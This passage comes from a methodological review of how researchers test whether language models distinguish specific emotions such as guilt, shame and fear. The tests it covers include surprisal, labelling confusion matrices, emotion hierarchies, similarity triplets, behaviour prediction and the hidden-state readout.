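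Surprisal from language models even seems to predict reading effort better than human answers in a cloze task. In this task, participants complete an unfinished sentence, and the share who give a particular word serves as its probability. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) examine why surprisal has this advantage. Surprisal also predicts reading effort in at least some short stories. When Takmaz and colleagues compared their models with eye-tracking data, surprisal at the critical word predicted how long people looked at it, including the length of their first fixation.

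A second human measure is the N400, a dip in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The dip is smaller when the context supports the word. In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2020) ran the sentences from eleven N400 experiments through two recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model. The networks' surprisal reproduced most of the N400 differences found in people.

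One of those experiments used sentence endings that fit to different degrees. The best ending for "The pizza was too hot to" is "eat". "Chew" is related to it but fits less well, and other sentences ended in unrelated words. The N400 was smallest for the best word, larger for related words and largest for unrelated ones. The larger network reproduced all three levels. The smaller one separated the best word from the rest, but not related words from unrelated ones (p = .820). This result alone would suggest that the smaller network represents only a coarse distinction. In another experiment, the sentences were about students going to the library to borrow a "book", a "page", a "hook" or a "sofa". The same small network gave "page" a lower surprisal than "sofa", as expected from the human data, so it could make the finer distinction even though the first set of sentences had not shown it.

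Surprisal also sometimes shows an effect that the N400 does not, and vice versa. In "The aunt heard that he had won the lottery", both networks gave "he" a higher surprisal than "she", but the N400 at the pronoun showed no effect. When sentences began with "few" instead of "most", the N400 showed a smaller benefit for typical words, but surprisal did not.

The largest known discrepancy is in garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. An example is "The girl fed the lamb remained calm despite having asked for beef", in which somebody has fed lamb to the girl. Readers take "fed" to be the main verb and have to reconsider at "remained". Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, explain the size of the problem with data that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read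 the critical words than in a version with "who was" before "fed". The surprisal of those words in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was about 4 bits higher. In ordinary sentences each bit adds about 2 milliseconds, so the predicted delay is

4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms,

nearly 40 times too small.

Timkey and colleagues tested whether the models fail because they consider more interpretations at once than people can. They used networks that build explicit grammatical analyses, and limited the number each network could keep, from 1,000 down to one. Tighter limits generally increased the predicted delay, except at the limit of one, where the analyses were poor. Even when they made the networks use only the wrong interpretation, the predicted delay was far too small. They suggest that readers go back and reanalyse the sentence, which takes time that surprisal doesn't account for. Readers could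 do something similar when they read that Suzanne is happy after her sad visit to the nursing home. The mismatch delays in the psychologists' experiments may therefore include time spent on reanalysis, which a model's surprisal doesn't capture.

If the rate of 2 milliseconds per bit also applied to emotion words, a reader would save only 6 milliseconds on a word eight times as probable as another, a difference of three bits. The 2003 and 2004 experiments could easily have missed a difference that small between "guilty" and "ashamed". A model that favours "guilty" by three bits may therefore be no more discriminating than the people whose reading times showed no difference. But the rate comes from ordinary sentences, and the garden-path results show that it can be badly wrong for other kinds.

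Researchers can still compare how people and models rank words when the two differ only in the size of an effect, but Hong and colleagues found a case where the order differed too. People read about Anne's sprinkles more slowly when the story had said that she had no decorations. When the story left the decorations out, they read as fast as when it mentioned them, presumably because anyone who knows about baking can assume she had some. The sprinkle sentence was more surprising after the denial than after the mention only for the larger models, such as GPT-3 and Vicuna. It was not less surprising after the omission than after the denial for any model. The denial at least mentions cake decorations, which may have made "sprinkles" more probable, as the uneaten apple did for "apple". This problem could also affect emotion tests, since Tom's story leaves out his guilt much as Anne's leaves out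 her decorations. But these models are several generations old, and later ones may do better.

### Surprisal as a measurement and as a theory

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, argue that researchers have come to treat a good statistical fit between surprisal and reading times as an explanation of reading. They compared the small models GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia were closely correlated (0.92). The researchers then applied the models' last prediction step to the hidden states of earlier layers, to see how each model arrived at its predictions. The words that people tend to choose became more probable gradually across Pythia's layers, whereas much of the change in GPT-2 came suddenly at the end. Two models can therefore produce almost the same surprisals through different computations, and neither model shows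 how people predict words.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also point to an error in Natural Stories, a collection of reading times cited in over 120 papers. The original release was misaligned by one word, so researchers had been matching surprisal with the reading time of a neighbouring word. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues ask what the good fits had meant if nobody noticed. The fits may be partly explained by difficulty carrying over to the next word, since even misaligned data would then show some relation. But the error does mean that a good fit is weak evidence for any particular account of what happens at a word.

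This criticism is stronger against using surprisal to explain human reading than against using it to test a language model. A psychologist explaining reading needs a theory that connects it to surprisal. A researcher testing whether a model distinguishes guilt from fear needs much less, because the word probabilities are the model's own output. If guilt stories raise the probability of "guilty" more than that of "afraid", and fear stories do the reverse, the model's predictions distinguish the two kinds of story, whether or not surprisal explains anything about people. The researcher needs the psychological theory only to claim that the model's distinctions are as fine as a human reader's.

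Buxó-Lugo and colleagues describe another dispute that matters for that comparison. Some researchers hold that reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability, others that it depends on the probability itself. If the logarithmic view is right, the rise in the probability of "guilty" from 0.0005 to 0.020 should have over five times the effect of a rise from 0.25 to 0.50. If the linear view is right, it should have less than a tenth of that effect. Specific emotion words often have low probabilities, where the two views differ most. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also found the weakest agreement between models and human completions at low probabilities, though the human figures there are uncertain too because few people give such words.

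### Words in pieces and words in competition

Human readers see whole words, but a model may process "guilty" as one token and "ashamed" as two, which can affect the comparison. Oh and Schuler (2024) trained models with vocabularies of between 256 and 128,000 tokens for *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power of Language Model*, where "granularity" means the size of tokens. With a very small vocabulary, "journey" splits into seven tokens while "to" remains one. Before training, when all tokens are equally probable, each extra token divides a word's probability by the size of the vocabulary, so "journey" starts out far less probable than "to". Training changes these probabilities, but the choice of vocabulary still affected how well surprisal predicted reading times. Models with larger tokens also generally gave higher surprisals in garden-path sentences.

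When a word has several tokens, Takmaz and colleagues compute its surprisal from only the first. This works reasonably well for comparing the same word in two contexts, but less well for two different words. If "ashamed" began with the token "ash", the probability of that token would include the probability of "ashen" and "ashes", so the surprisal of "ashamed" would look too low. Using the probability of the whole word is better.

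Calculating a word's probability also requires accounting for where the word ends. In many models, the token that starts a word includes the space before it, but nothing marks where the word stops. The probability of "guilt" may then include the probability of "guilty", if the model writes the longer word as "guilt" plus "y". As a result, the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than one. Oh and Schuler correct for this by counting the following space as part of the word.

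Synonyms raise a different problem. A reader can find "guilty" and "ashamed" equally easy, because reading one word faster doesn't slow the other, but a model's probabilities for all possible continuations must add up to one. If three words fit a story equally well and share a probability of 0.12, each gets 0.04. In another story, a single word may get the full 0.12, making its surprisal 1.6 bits lower, although the model may have identified both emotions equally well. Other words and phrases also take up probability. After "he felt", a model may put much of its probability on "a pang of guilt" or "terrible", leaving little for "guilty".

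Grouping the synonyms makes it possible to separate these effects:

surprisal(word) = surprisal(group) + surprisal(word, given the group).

The surprisal of the group comes from the summed probability of its words. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that "ashamed" has the same probabilities as "guilty" both with and without the story, so that the story raises their total from 0.001 to 0.040. The group gains 5.3 bits, but each word still has half of the total. If "guilty" had instead risen to 0.030 and "ashamed" to 0.010, the group would have gained just as much, but the share of "guilty" would have grown from a half to three quarters, adding 0.6 bits to that word's gain. A researcher who reports only the surprisal of "guilty" can't separate the group's gain from the gain within the group, and only the gain within the group bears on whether the model distinguishes guilt from shame.

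### Stories the model may have read

Unlike the participants in 1992, a language model may have seen the stories before, because papers have described and reprinted them for decades, often together with the emotion each one should suggest. For example, *Complementary Advantages of ChatGPTs and Human Readers in Reasoning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) prints two of the stories in full and lists all 24 emotions. Michaelov and Bergen put the sentences from their eleven experiments online as text files.

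A model that has memorised "It would be weeks before Tom's guilt would subside" can give "guilt" a high probability without inferring anything. Memorisation raises the probability of the word the psychologists chose relative to its synonyms, as a fine representation of guilt would. Subtracting a baseline doesn't correct for this, because the memory takes effect only when the story is present.

Researchers who train their own models can remove the test material from the training data. Oh and Schuler left out a Wikipedia article that overlapped substantially with their reading texts. Outsiders testing a commercial model cannot do this, but they can write new stories with the same structure and different events. If the model gives "guilty" a higher probability than "ashamed" only in the published stories, memorisation is the likely reason.

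### Stories in place of participants

Psychologists average reading times over many people because the times vary so much. A model with fixed settings gives essentially the same probability every time it processes the same text. A difference of 0.01 bits between "guilty" and "ashamed" will therefore appear every time the researcher repeats the test, but may disappear after a small change to the story.

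The variation that matters is now between stories and between wordings. Each story should count as one observation, averaged over several openings of the target sentence. Suppose the advantage of "guilty" over "ashamed" varies between guilt stories with a standard deviation of 2 bits. With 24 stories, the standard error of the average is 2/√24, or about 0.4 bits, and only writing more stories will reduce it, however many times the researcher runs the existing ones. The 1992 set contains 24 stories for 24 different emotions, so it can support an average over emotions, but its single guilt story provides little evidence about guilt in particular. Using many models as if they were participants doesn't replace writing more stories, because a quirk of one story can affect every model.

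Brief searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web in October 2026 found no study that tests the full graded set of comparison words using a model's word probabilities, though one may exist. The nearest precedent is from 2023, when Zhou and colleagues gave the 1992 stories to Chinese secondary-school students and to two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replaced the target sentence with an explicit fill-in-the-blank question, such as "At that moment, John felt ___", and recorded answers instead of probabilities. They had each version of ChatGPT fill in 82 questionnaires, to match the number of usable ones from the students.

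The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was the original word or a synonym in an online thesaurus. The GPT-4 version was never correct for anger, because it answered "betrayed" in all 82 rounds. Its most frequent answers for callousness and happiness, "indifferent" and "proud", also counted as wrong. These answers have the right valence and are often specific, so the scores measure agreement with a word list more than how finely the model distinguishes emotions. For fear, the same version gave "fearful" 65 times and "anxious" 58 times in 82 rounds, so some answers must have contained several words. The students divided their answers among "scared", "afraid" and "nervous". The researchers assumed that each story implies one emotion, although Gygax, Oakhill and Garnham had found in 2003 that people accept several.

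The 82 questionnaires are also repeated draws from one model rather than answers from 82 participants, so they estimate that model's preferences more precisely without adding independent evidence. They can't show much about unlikely words either. A word with a probability of 0.004 would appear on average once in 250 answers, so 82 rounds would probably not produce it. The GPT-4 version answered "betrayed" all 82 times, which doesn't show whether "angry" was its close second choice or no more likely than "shy".

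## Which other output tests can reveal fine distinctions?

Zhou and colleagues gave ChatGPT the 1992 stories and counted each answer as right or wrong. That scoring ignores which wrong answer the model gave. A model that answers "ashamed" after every guilt story and "worried" after every fear story would score zero on both emotions, although its answers distinguish them perfectly. Several other output tests can detect such distinctions, and some don't need emotion words.

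### Labels and confusion matrices

In a labelling test, a model reads texts whose emotion the researchers already know and picks a label for each from a list. A confusion matrix shows the results, with one row for each true emotion and one column for each possible answer. Each cell gives the share of texts with that emotion that received that answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal.

Differences between rows matter more for granularity than the diagonal does. If a model's answers depend only on valence, all unpleasant emotions have the same row, apart from chance variation. If guilt and fear have different rows, the model's answers distinguish them, even if most of those answers are wrong.

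In *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects quantitative reasoning, people and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled texts with one of six emotions or "neutral". Both were least accurate on anger, mainly because they mistook it for disgust.

| Labeller and true emotion | Answered "anger" | Answered "disgust" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, anger | 55% | 15% | 30% |
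| People, disgust | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, anger | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, disgust | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The two rows for the model are quite different, even though its accuracy on anger is only 48 per cent. Someone who saw only the model's answers to equal numbers of angry and disgusted texts could guess "disgust" whenever the model did and "anger" otherwise. These guesses would be right for 56 per cent of the angry texts and all of the disgusted ones, or 78 per cent overall. If the model registered only valence, they would be right 50 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 90 per cent for people's answers.

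On ten further texts, no emotion won a majority of people's votes, and the votes were always split among anger, disgust and fear. This fits the idea that valence is easier to recognise than specific emotions, though the majority labelled two of the twenty angry texts as joyful.

A labeller may also prefer one answer for reasons that have little to do with the text, and this fills up a column of the matrix. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, produced such columns by adding a few words to the prompt. When Llama 3.1 405B answered "as an Asian person", it labelled many stories about anger, fear and sadness as "shame". As a Hindu it tended to answer "guilt", and as a physically disabled person it wrongly labelled 26.5 per cent of all the emotions as "frustration". These biases are troubling, and they also show that a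 model can give the same label to stories that it labels differently under another prompt. A full column is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot distinguish the rows.

The "true" label can be wrong too. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) hides the word people used for their own feelings in a post and compares it with the word a model fills in. An expert on emotion preferred the model's "frustrated" to one writer's "numb", but preferred another writer's "hopeless" to the model's "confused" because the situation was bad rather than unclear.

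### A tree of emotions from word probabilities

A single answer per text still doesn't show the model's second choice, so Okawa and colleagues used the probabilities of all the labels. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences describing emotionally diverse situations. After each sentence they added "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded the probabilities that another model gave to 135 emotion words from a 1987 study of human emotion concepts by Shaver and colleagues. This method doesn't require anyone to label the sentences with the correct emotions.

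The probabilities form a matrix Y with one row for each sentence and one column for each word. (For each sentence, the researchers kept the 100 most probable emotion words.) Multiplying Y by its own transpose gives a matrix of 135 rows and 135 columns:

C = YᵀY, so that C_ab = Σₙ Yₙₐ Yₙ_b.

C_ab is large if words a and b tend to be probable after the same sentences. Yₙₐ Yₙ_b is the chance of drawing a and then b in two independent draws from the model's probabilities for one sentence, not the chance that a character feels both emotions. A model that is undecided between guilt and fear can produce the same number as one that represents a mixture of the two.

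Okawa and colleagues then make word a the child of word b, meaning that a is a more specific form of b, if two conditions hold:

- **Implication:** C_ab / Σᵢ C_ai > t
- **Asymmetry:** C_ab / Σᵢ C_ib < C_ab / Σᵢ C_ai

The researcher chooses the threshold t, a number between 0 and 1. Under the researchers' assumptions, the left side of the implication condition approximates the probability of b given a. So b must often be probable where a is, and this connection must be stronger than the one from b to a.

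Three invented situations show how the rule works for joy and optimism.

| Situation | Joy | Optimism | Joy² | Optimism² | Joy × optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The sums are the entries of C. For optimism, the ratio is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.25) = 0.60, and for joy it is 0.38 / (0.38 + 1.25) = 0.23. With a threshold of 0.3, which the researchers used for some of their trees, optimism falls under joy but not the reverse.

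The researchers built trees for four models. GPT-2 had no meaningful tree, while the three Llama models had larger and deeper trees as their size increased. Total path length (the sum of the depths of all the words in a tree) and average depth both grew with model size across the thresholds they tried. They also compared the trees with the emotion wheel of Shaver and colleagues, which groups the words into families. One comparison used the clusters of words in each tree, and the other counted the steps between two words.

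| Model | Parameters | Tree | Correlation with wheel, clusters | Correlation with wheel, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | No meaningful tree | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Smallest of the three | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Larger and deeper | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Largest and deepest | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The largest model had the most complex tree, but the 70B model's tree was closer to the human wheel on both measures.

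The groupings also appeared when the researchers replaced "emotion" with "sentiment" in the prompt, tested versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, or used the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. The last check matters most because GPT-4o had written the 5,000 sentences, and its instructions allowed emotion words such as "optimistic", which leave a model little to infer.

### Could a merely frequent word become a parent?

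It could, and the asymmetry condition doesn't prevent it. Both sides of the condition have the same numerator, C_ab, so it only compares the denominators. It holds whenever b has the larger row sum in C, which roughly means that b is the more common word. It doesn't reflect which situations the two words go with.

The remaining condition is implication. Suppose the probabilities of the 135 words add up to one after every sentence, and one word gets a probability of 0.4 whatever the sentence is about. Its share of every other word's row in C is then exactly 0.4, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so every less common word becomes a child of that word.

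Something similar happens in the invented example. Joy makes up 72 per cent of the matrix total (1.63 of 2.26) but only 60 per cent of the row for optimism. Joy is therefore *less* probable than usual in situations where optimism is likely, and optimism is placed under joy only because joy is so common. Dividing the ratio by the parent's overall share would correct for this, much as subtracting a baseline does for surprisal. Here the result is 0.60 / 0.72 = 0.84, and a value below 1 is a reason to reject the link.

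A model that tracked only valence would also produce a tidy tree. If "sadness" had a probability of 0.4 after every unpleasant sentence and "joy" 0.4 after every pleasant one, the unpleasant words would all become children of sadness and the pleasant ones children of joy. The tree would correlate somewhat with the human wheel, where words of opposite valence mostly belong to different families. Only branches within one valence, such as anger words under one parent and fear words under another, are evidence of finer distinctions. The Llama trees contain such groups, so neither frequency nor valence can fully explain the trees. It would help to have the correlations for unpleasant words alone.

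The lack of a tree for GPT-2 is harder to interpret, because a model that spreads its probability over many words may favour "guilt" slightly but reliably after guilt stories without any ratio reaching the threshold. A lower threshold or a corrected ratio might reveal distinctions that the tree leaves out.

### How many kinds of situation does an accuracy of 15.2 per cent require?

In a second experiment, Okawa and colleagues tested how accurately Llama 3.1 405B could name the emotion in a scenario. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of the 135 emotion words, with instructions not to use the word itself. Llama gave the right word for 15.2 per cent of the scenarios. When the researchers merged the words into six families (love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear), its accuracy was 87.1 per cent.

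These figures seem to describe a model that recognises the family and little else. But 15.2 per cent is far more than such a model could achieve. The paper does not make this argument, which is simple arithmetic on its figures. Suppose a model distinguishes only K kinds of situation and gives the same answer to every scenario of one kind. It then uses at most K different words, and each can be right for at most the 20 scenarios written for it, so

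accuracy ≤ 20K / (20 × 135) = K / 135.

A model that distinguished exactly the six families could therefore be right at most 4.4 per cent of the time (6/135). An accuracy of 15.2 per cent requires K to be at least 0.152 × 135 = 20.5, so the model must distinguish at least 21 kinds of situation.

The same reasoning applies to the accuracy on families, which differ in size. There are 37 sadness words, 33 joy words, 29 anger words, 17 fear words, 16 love words and 3 surprise words. A model that could only tell pleasant situations from unpleasant ones would put at most 70 of every 135 scenarios (52 per cent) in the right family. Even a model that could tell four kinds of situation apart would reach at most 85.9 per cent, just below Llama's 87.1 per cent.

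Sampling error affects the figure of 21 kinds only slightly. If the 2,700 scenarios were independent, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points, and an accuracy two standard errors lower would still require 19 kinds. The uncertainty is larger than this because GPT-4o wrote the scenarios for each word as a set, so they may resemble one another. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to raise a model's accuracy from 4.4 to 15.2 per cent.

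The wording of the scenarios is a bigger problem. The instructions forbade the emotion word but not related words, so a scenario for "fear" could describe somebody as "afraid". Stock situations could also give the answer away. If GPT-4o put most lonely characters in an empty flat, a model could answer "loneliness" from the flat alone. The bound counts the kinds of text that the model's answers distinguish, and some of these may differ more in vocabulary or setting than in emotion. Rewriting the scenarios with new settings would show how much of the accuracy remains.

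This is also only a lower bound. A model could distinguish all 135 kinds and still score badly by answering "happiness" where the list has "joy", since near-synonyms in the label vocabulary count as errors. The bound doesn't identify the 21 kinds, so the model could still merge guilt and shame. The study has no human score for comparison, because its 60 participants chose only among the six families.

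### Similarity judgements

Researchers can avoid labels by asking the model which situations are alike. In a pairwise test, the model rates the similarity of two items, say from 1 to 7. In an odd-one-out test, it sees three items and removes the one that fits least, which marks the other two as the most similar pair. With 135 items, there are 9,045 pairs and 400,995 sets of three, so researchers usually ask about a sample. They then give each item a position in a space, so that items the model often keeps together are close.

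The choice of items determines how fine a distinction the test can detect. A model that registered only valence could pick pride as the odd one out from stories about guilt, shame and pride, but it would have to guess if the stories were about guilt, shame and fear. If half the items are pleasant and half unpleasant, three quarters of randomly chosen triplets mix the two. On those triplets, the valence-only model would make the same choice as a model that drew much finer distinctions. On the rest, it would match by chance a third of the time, bringing total agreement to 83 per cent. High overall agreement with human choices may therefore reflect little more than valence, and agreement on triplets of a single valence is far more informative.

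Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, ran this kind of test with 2,180 videos that evoke emotions, which can form about 1.7 billion triplets. Llama 3.1 judged 5.5 million of them from written descriptions, and Qwen2-VL, which processes images as well as text, judged 7.1 million from the videos themselves. For each model, the researchers then described every video with 30 numbers that predicted the model's choices.

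These numbers contained much more than valence. The researchers averaged the positions of the videos in each of 34 emotion categories, then checked whether the three averages nearest to each video included the one for its own category. They did for 72 per cent of the videos with Llama and 70 per cent with Qwen2-VL. By the argument above, a model that registered only valence could reach at most 6/34, or 18 per cent, if the categories were all the same size. Unequal categories would raise that limit.

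The human comparison is less direct. Collecting millions of choices from people was impractical, so Du and colleagues simulated them from earlier ratings of the same videos. The resulting positions put 98.6 per cent of videos near the right category, but the categories came from the same ratings. The two models also received different information, since Llama was given written descriptions of the videos. Qwen2-VL separated romance from sexual desire, but Llama did not. The researchers attribute such differences to Qwen2-VL's visual training, but the descriptions may instead have left out the details needed to make the distinction.

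Nobody tells the model which kind of similarity to judge, so it may not group the items by emotion. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares language models with people on triplets of words. In the examples it gives, people sometimes paired words by association, such as "cat" with "meow", while models more often paired things of the same type, such as "cat" with "rat". Stories are ambiguous in the same way, and a model may group Tom's story with another theft story because both involve shops.

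A researcher can use triplets of stories in which topic and emotion suggest different groupings. One triplet might contain Tom's story, a story about a woman who forgets her sister's birthday, and one about a shop assistant who is alone when a robber comes in. If the model groups Tom with the woman, it has given more weight to their shared guilt than to the shop setting he shares with the assistant. If it groups him with the assistant, it may still represent his guilt but give more weight to the setting. Asking about the characters' feelings reduces this ambiguity, although the model may then label the emotions internally and compare the labels.

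Researchers can also infer similarity from questions that don't mention it. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) has models rate the emotions in videos, then compares the distances between videos in the models' ratings with those in human ratings. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) asks how somebody in a situation would evaluate it. Its 270 scenarios imply 15 emotions, and eight models and 72 people rated each scenario they saw on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell pairs of emotions apart from these ratings. Its accuracy, averaged over pairs and corrected for unequal numbers of examples, was 94–97 per cent for the models' ratings and 76 per cent for the human ones.

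The models' ratings were more distinct than the human ratings for every pair of emotions. But the human figure combines people who disagree with one another, so it doesn't show how finely any single person distinguishes emotions. The prompts also named the emotion after the words "and you felt", so a model could rate guilt and fear differently because of what it has learned about those two words, without inferring anything from the scenario.

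When the researchers removed the emotion word, the models' ratings separated the emotions less, though still more than the human ratings did. When the models had to name the emotion, they named a different one from the intended one 47 per cent of the time on average. If the scenarios are spread evenly over the 15 emotions, a model must distinguish at least eight kinds of situation to be right 53 per cent of the time. The models could therefore distinguish several kinds of situation from the text alone, but fewer than their ratings with named emotions suggest.

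Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, compare guilt with shame more directly. They took 450 short scenarios from an existing data set, each showing somebody breaking a social norm, and asked 871 people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, which emotions that person would feel and how strongly. Guilt and shame rose and fell together more closely in the models' answers than in people's, while shame and embarrassment did so less closely in the models' answers.

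The human correlations used individual ratings, which vary a good deal from person to person, while the model correlations used one rating per scenario. The extra variation would weaken the human correlations, so it may explain part of the difference for guilt and shame. It can't explain why shame and embarrassment correlate more strongly in people than in the models. This evidence suggests that the models divide these three emotions somewhat differently from people, but comparing only guilt with shame would make it seem that the models just distinguish emotions less finely.

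### Predicting what a character does next

Emotions of the same valence can lead to different actions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives the usual account that anger leads to confrontation, fear to avoidance or flight, and guilt to attempts to repair the harm. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) describes a similar contrast between two much closer emotions, with shame leading people to hide or withdraw and guilt leading them to make amends. A model that distinguishes a guilty Tom from a frightened or ashamed one should therefore assign different probabilities to what he does next. The researcher can test this without using any emotion word, by comparing the probabilities of "Tom told the owner what he had done" and "Tom stopped going near the shop".

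But the plot can suggest an action by itself, since a model may have learned that thieves in stories often confess. A fair test needs the same events with different feelings. In one version, Tom might keep thinking about his friend's unpaid rent, and in the other, he might keep wondering whether the shop has a camera. If confession is more probable in the first version and avoidance is more probable in the second, the theft can't explain the difference, because it is in both. The difference could still come from the particular details rather than the emotions, so the researcher should use several different details for each emotion.

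In *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, Yongsatianchot (2023) gave three early OpenAI models a clinical questionnaire about stressful stories that develop over time. Some of the situations are easier to control or change than others, and people cope with them differently. The models' answers changed as a story developed, much as people's do, but did not differ between the types of situation as theory and human data predicted. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

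*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows a clearer distinction within one valence. It examines how emotions change a model's judgement of whether an act is acceptable. Positive emotions generally made acts more acceptable and negative ones less. But remorse made them more acceptable, as it did for all the human annotators, and pride made them less acceptable for most models. Anger and disgust consistently made acts less acceptable to the models. Since remorse, anger and disgust are all unpleasant, valence alone can't explain why remorse had the opposite effect to the other two. However, signs of remorse may affect the judgement because they contain an admission of wrongdoing, not because of the feeling.

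Rai and colleagues also asked what observers of a broken norm would do. In people's answers, the chance that an observer would punish the offender rose gradually with the strength of the observer's emotion. For several models, punishment was close to certain even at moderate strength, so their predictions distinguished fewer degrees of an emotion. The researchers counted gossip, confrontation, avoidance and reporting together as punishment, so the result doesn't show whether anger and disgust led to different kinds. Their main scores also merged the eight emotions into broad groups, and several models came close to the maximum. The researchers conclude that this scoring is too coarse to separate the models. The questions about behaviour concern only observers, so they leave out the apologies and evasions that would distinguish an offender who feels guilt from one who feels shame.

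A model may also recognise a character's mental state but fail to use it to predict behaviour. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests this with short stories, asking the model first whether a character is aware of something and then what the character will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4 per cent of the questions about mental states but only 28.9 per cent of those about behaviour.

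Each question has two possible answers, so guessing without any information about the character would score about 50 per cent. A score of 28.9 means that the model systematically preferred the wrong action. When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of the character's mental state, its accuracy on behaviour rose to 63.2 per cent. *SimpleToM* reports that several larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, have the same weakness, with a drop of at least 30 per cent between the two kinds of question. However, o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, still predicted 84.1 per cent of the behaviour correctly. These stories concern knowledge, and the gap for emotions may be different.

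If a model in a consequences test predicts different actions for a guilty and a frightened Tom, and the events are otherwise the same, its outputs depend on something finer than valence. But a model may distinguish the two feelings and still predict the same action for both. *Can LLMs improve the accuracy of behavior prediction*, a study of people in high-pressure jobs, uses three prompts that could help to detect this. One asks only for the person's decision, another states the person's emotion first, and the third has the model name the emotion before it predicts the decision. Suppose a model predicts the same action for both versions of Tom's story when asked directly, but predicts a confession and an escape after naming "guilt" and "fear" itself. The stories then contained enough for the model to distinguish the feelings, but when asked directly it didn't use that distinction to predict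 what Tom would do.

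## What can outputs show about internal representations in principle?

A model that predicts the same action whether Tom feels guilty or frightened may still represent the two feelings differently. Different hidden states can lead to the same output, so every output-based probe has this limit, even without practical problems such as having too few stories.

For a text x, let h(x) be the model's hidden states and P(x) the word probabilities it computes from them. This computation is essentially deterministic, so P(x) = F(h(x)) for some fixed function F, and a function can't give two results for the same input:

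P(x) ≠ P(x′) ⟹ h(x) ≠ h(x′).

If a model's outputs differ, there must be a difference inside the model. Equal outputs don't prove that the internal states are the same, because the model may produce the same output from two different states, just as squaring turns both 2 and −2 into 4.

However, the difference inside the model may not be about emotion. Telling Tom's story in a more formal style may change the hidden states a lot. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a heuristic reason to expect this. A passage and its continuation usually share an author, so a model that learns to predict the continuation should use some of its hidden state to represent the author's wording and style. A difference in outputs is evidence about emotion only if it varies with the emotion across many stories that differ in wording and plot.

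### How a hidden state produces word probabilities

In the last step of its computation, a model uses only the final hidden state, which is the one at the last layer and the last position in the text. I write it h from here on. The model also has an output vector u for every word in its vocabulary. (As before, words here stand for tokens.) The score of a word is the dot product of its output vector with h, meaning that the model multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The scores then determine the probabilities:

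score(w) = u_w · h

P(w) = exp(score(w)) / Σ_v exp(score(v)).

Suppose a model's hidden states had only two entries, and it computed (−2, 1) after a guilt story and (−2, −1) after a fear story. A readout along (1, 0) takes only the first entry, which stands for good or bad, so it gives −2 for both stories and can't separate them. A readout along (0, 1) separates them, giving 1 for guilt and −1 for fear.

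| Word | Output vector | Score after guilt story | Score after fear story | Probability after guilt story | Probability after fear story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0) | −2 | −2 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| bad | (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 24% | 24% |
| guilty | (−1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 66% | 9% |
| afraid | (−1, −1) | 1 | 3 | 9% | 66% |

The probabilities of the other two words differ between the stories, which shows that the model registers more than valence. A researcher who looked only at "good" and "bad" might miss this, because each of those words is equally probable after both stories.

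The contrast between a guilt story G and a fear story F, which an earlier section built from four surprisals, has a simple meaning in these terms. The denominators cancel, leaving

contrast = (u_guilty − u_afraid) · (h_G − h_F),

in units of the natural logarithm. Here it is (0, 2) · (0, 2) = 4, or 5.8 bits. The contrast measures how much the two states differ along one direction, and the choice of words sets that direction. A contrast of zero shows that the states do not differ along it, but they may still differ along others.

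### What the whole vocabulary reveals

The logarithm of the ratio of two word probabilities is

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = (u_a − u_b) · h.

If we know the output vectors, we can solve this equation for h. After the guilt story, comparing "good" with "bad" gives 2h₁ = −4, and comparing "guilty" with "bad" gives h₂ = 1, so three words are enough to recover the whole state, (−2, 1).

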